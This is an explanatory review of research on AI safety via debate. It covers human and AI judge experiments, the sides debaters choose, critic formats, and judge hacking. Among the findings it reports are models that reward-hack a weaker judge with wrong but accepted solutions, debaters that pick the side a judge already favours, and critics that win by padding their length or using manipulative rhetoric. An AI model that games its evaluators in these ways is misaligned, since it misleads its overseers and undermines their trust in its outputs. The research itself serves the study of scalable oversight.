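In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment, skeptical judges started out almost as accurate as mainstream ones, so their general beliefs had caused few errors for debate to correct. In the closest follow-up, Carro and colleagues wrote questions on which a wrong general belief leads to a wrong specific answer. Other recent studies look at how debaters behave when they know the judge's views, when debate helps AI judges, and what happens when developers use debate in training.

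### People with mistaken beliefs about technology

The questions cover ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models. For each, the team wrote a true and a false general statement, then ten matching pairs of specific statements. One false general statement is that nobody has built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The matching true specific statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. Someone who believes there are no such aircraft will probably prefer the false alternative, that the government funded exploratory research and then gave up.

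Each participant chose between the general statements and between the specific ones, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate about the specific statements and answered again. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns of up to 100 words each and no information about the participant's beliefs. Each debater had to stay consistent with the general statement on its side. In the supersonic debate, one debater argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist," while the other, writing at the same time, pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976.

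The team analyzed 507 human decisions from five experiments, and nobody judged more than one debate or consultancy. In the main debate experiment, accuracy among 92 people rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Nineteen of them corrected a wrong answer and four gave up a right one. In the consultancy experiment, accuracy among 80 people fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

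Most of the improvement came from people with the wrong general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. Of these 45 people, 13 corrected their answer and two switched from a right answer to a wrong one. This change would be significant as a single test (p ≈ 0.007), but it wasn't after the team adjusted for the many tests it ran (p = 0.163).

The main experiment probably overstates the benefit. Its participants began below 50%, so they had more mistakes to correct than people who were guessing would have had. Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone, and they improved less. The bottom row of the table combines all three groups.

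| People who read a debate | Number | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Before a discussion with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| All three | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |

The combined gain of about 10 points is close to the 7 points that Rahman and colleagues found. It is also based on more people. A result of 58.6% of 324 is clearly better than guessing, while 57.6% of 92 is not.

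The advantage over consultancy is less certain. Final accuracy was 8.9 points higher with debate, but with groups this small, a gap that size would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The difference in improvement was larger, but the debate group started 10 points lower. The groups also differed in pay (about £17 an hour for debate judges and about £11 for consultancy judges) and in the share of judges who held the correct general belief (51% for debate and 60% for consultancy).

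Another 89 people read a debate on one specific question and then answered a different question about the same technology. After the debate about the supersonic ban, for example, the new question was whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial or test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, which was not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, because 58.4% is close to the main experiment's 57.6%. But the confidence interval for the difference between the two figures runs from about −15 to +13 points, so the benefit could be much smaller or larger on a related question.

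The team also tested whether several judges do better than one. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and weighted each person's vote by their confidence. These groups went from 45.8% correct to 65.3% (p = .028). A simple majority vote reached 62.5%, or two fewer correct groups. People who discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes afterward became more confident, but their accuracy barely changed (63.0% before talking and 62.2% after).

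### How the study compares with Rahman and colleagues'

Both studies found that people judged claims more accurately after a debate, and that an adviser with an assigned side did not improve their accuracy overall. Each person in Carro and colleagues' study judged only once, which avoided the practice and selection effects in the earlier comparison. Beliefs also mattered much more to the answers in Carro and colleagues' study. Before the debate, people with the correct general belief were right 61.7% of the time and people with the wrong one 20.0%, a far wider gap than between Rahman and colleagues' two groups.

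The study again assigned the consultant a side, so the human results don't show whether debate beats an adviser that is usually right. It also had no group that read the facts without a debate, though one sentence about Concorde might have been enough to persuade someone who doubts that supersonic airliners ever existed. The team wrote the statements without having experts check them, and some of the official answers are debatable. For example, the team counted as false the statement that nobody has yet made human organs by 3D printing.

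The bigger difference is that Carro and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar subjects to see how debate works when beliefs are weak. Their judges' average confidence at the start was only 58 out of 100. Few people's politics or friendships are tied to their beliefs about whether supersonic aircraft exist, so they risk little by changing their minds. Someone who has distrusted vaccines for years may find it much harder. The study shows that debate can correct mistakes caused by unfamiliarity with a subject, but it doesn't test the beliefs tied to people's identity that make COVID-19 and climate change controversial.

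### AI judges with assigned beliefs

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges, first without any assigned belief and then with instructions to hold the true or the false general belief. The table shows their accuracy before and after the debate.

| AI judge | No assigned belief | Assigned the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
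| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% → 47.5% | 11.3% → 17.5% |

When the models had no assigned belief, only GPT-5.2's gain (p = .044) and the loss by Gemma, a small model from Google, were significant. Claude Sonnet 4's decline narrowly missed significance (p = .068). Most of these models already got most of the answers right before the debate, so a debate could correct few answers and could lead the models to abandon correct ones.

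After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly more accurate when its prior belief was true and slightly less accurate when it was false, as if it took from each debate whatever supported its side. Irving and Askell had feared that some judges would respond this way. Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% with the true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% with the false one, probably because the model tended to defer to its only adviser.

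These results conflict with Rahman and colleagues' finding that personas made GPT-4o a better judge. Their persona judges reached 77% to 78% accuracy after debate, while GPT-4o with an assigned belief reached 60.9% here, averaged over true and false beliefs. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap. Few answers in the COVID-19 personas settled the claim under debate, whereas a false belief about supersonic aircraft directly implies the wrong answer. A persona judge's high accuracy on COVID-19 claims is therefore weak evidence that it can overcome a false belief about the claim itself.

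However, Carro and colleagues' judges may not have been stubborn in the way people are. The researchers instructed them to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. A model that kept its false belief might just have been following the first instruction.

### Debaters that know their judge

Rahman and colleagues told some debaters about the judge's beliefs, but they assigned the sides, so one debater always had to argue for the truth. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) let models choose a side. They first asked four models 145 questions without an agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, and identified the answer each model gave consistently. They then described a judge who would probably disagree with that answer and asked the model to choose a side to defend.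 For example, a model that put duty above retribution would be told that the judge was vindictive.

The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge over the one they had favored themselves, both when they expected an opponent and when they would be the only adviser. This is a serious problem for chosen-side consultancy, because the judge then hears only the view they already held. In a debate, the opponent still argues for the other side. Models may be less willing to switch sides on factual questions than on moral ones, but the study didn't test that.

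The study also didn't test whether pleasing the judge works, because the AI model that judged the debates had instructions to be objective and did not play the character described to the debaters. With this neutral judge, models were more persuasive when they defended their own view. That is mildly encouraging for debate if the model's view is correct, but it helps the wrong answer if the model is mistaken.

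The study also found that the second speaker had a large advantage when debaters took turns, because that speaker could answer the first and had the last word. The 2026 study therefore had both debaters write at the same time and showed the judge each debate in both orders. Some small models favored whichever argument came first. Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta, was right 83.3% of the time when the correct argument came first and 42.4% when it came second.

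### When debate helps AI judges

AI judges don't reliably benefit from debate, even when they have no false belief to overcome. Elasky and Nakasako, of Palaestra Research, first got mostly negative results on programming problems and visual puzzles. Two debaters each proposed a solution, and a weaker judge could accept both, one or neither. Debate was less accurate than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and more accurate in only one. Showing the judge the solutions without any arguments usually worked as well or better.

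The judge did worst when both solutions were wrong. On programming problems, with GPT-5-mini debating and GPT-5-nano judging, the judge was right about such pairs 11% of the time after a debate and 62% of the time after two separate consultancies. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other and assumed one of them was right.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used a different format in their next experiments, reported in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model proposed a solution, and a second model, the critic, decided whether to agree with it. The baseline was a consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution alone. They found that adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, with gains of 7 to 16 points on a score that weights recognizing correct and incorrect solutions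 equally. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics in an update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, and reported gains in five of eight combinations of models and subject. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit of debate, even when rebuttals followed.

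A commenter on the update objected that a critic free to agree is not an adversary, so the format is closer to an improved grading tool than to debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted that it was not adversarial. This matters because their judges relied heavily on the critic. In one pairing, the judge's score was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. They think the judges were probably mostly accepting the critic's view without checking it. A weak judge can benefit from trusting a capable, honest critic, but the same trust would be dangerous if the critic were deceptive.

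### Exploiting a judge's errors

According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that dishonest debaters could win by exploiting judges' systematic errors, and that diverse juries might reduce this risk. A larger jury won't help if its members share the same error. In Carro and colleagues' tests, going from three to seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs did not significantly improve accuracy. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% for panels of seven judges drawn from different models.

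Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric alone could sway human judges. They generated 68 debates about who committed the crime in a detective story, and each of 369 people judged one. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as padding its case, adding jargon or relying on logical fallacies. Manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 points toward the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side accused the real culprit. The effect may be smaller for manipulation in general, because the team kept only debates in which the manipulation had swayed at least one of six AI judges.

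Judges were also right more often when the side accusing the culprit spoke first (63%, compared with 41%). However, there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the gap could be due to the two stories in which that side went first being easier.

Liu and colleagues told their debaters which tricks to use, but training can lead a model to find such tricks by itself. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. Without debate, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. This is called reward hacking. In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which received more reward when the judge rejected the solution.

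Debate made the judge much harder to fool. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% when the reward came from the known answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters more than the peak itself because, on tasks with no answer key, developers wouldn't know when to stop training before accuracy declined.

This worked only after the team limited the critic's length. In early runs with no limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain real errors. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. A word limit counters a judge's preference for long arguments, but a debater could still appeal to the judge's false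 beliefs in a single sentence.

### Changing strong beliefs without a debate

Strong beliefs can change without an opposing debater. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Science, 2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory and answered each person's evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

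*Dialogues with Large Language Models Reduce Conspiracy Beliefs Even When the AI Is Perceived as Human* (Boissin et al., 2025) tested whether this depended on people's trust in AI. The researchers told some of the 955 participants they were talking to a human expert. The conversations worked about equally well either way, which suggests the arguments themselves changed people's minds.

These beliefs were much more like those of Rahman and colleagues' skeptics than a mistaken idea about supersonic aircraft is. But the researchers chose the AI's side in advance by telling it to argue against whichever theory a participant described. A judge supervising a more capable AI system doesn't know which side is right and can't assume that the system is truthful.
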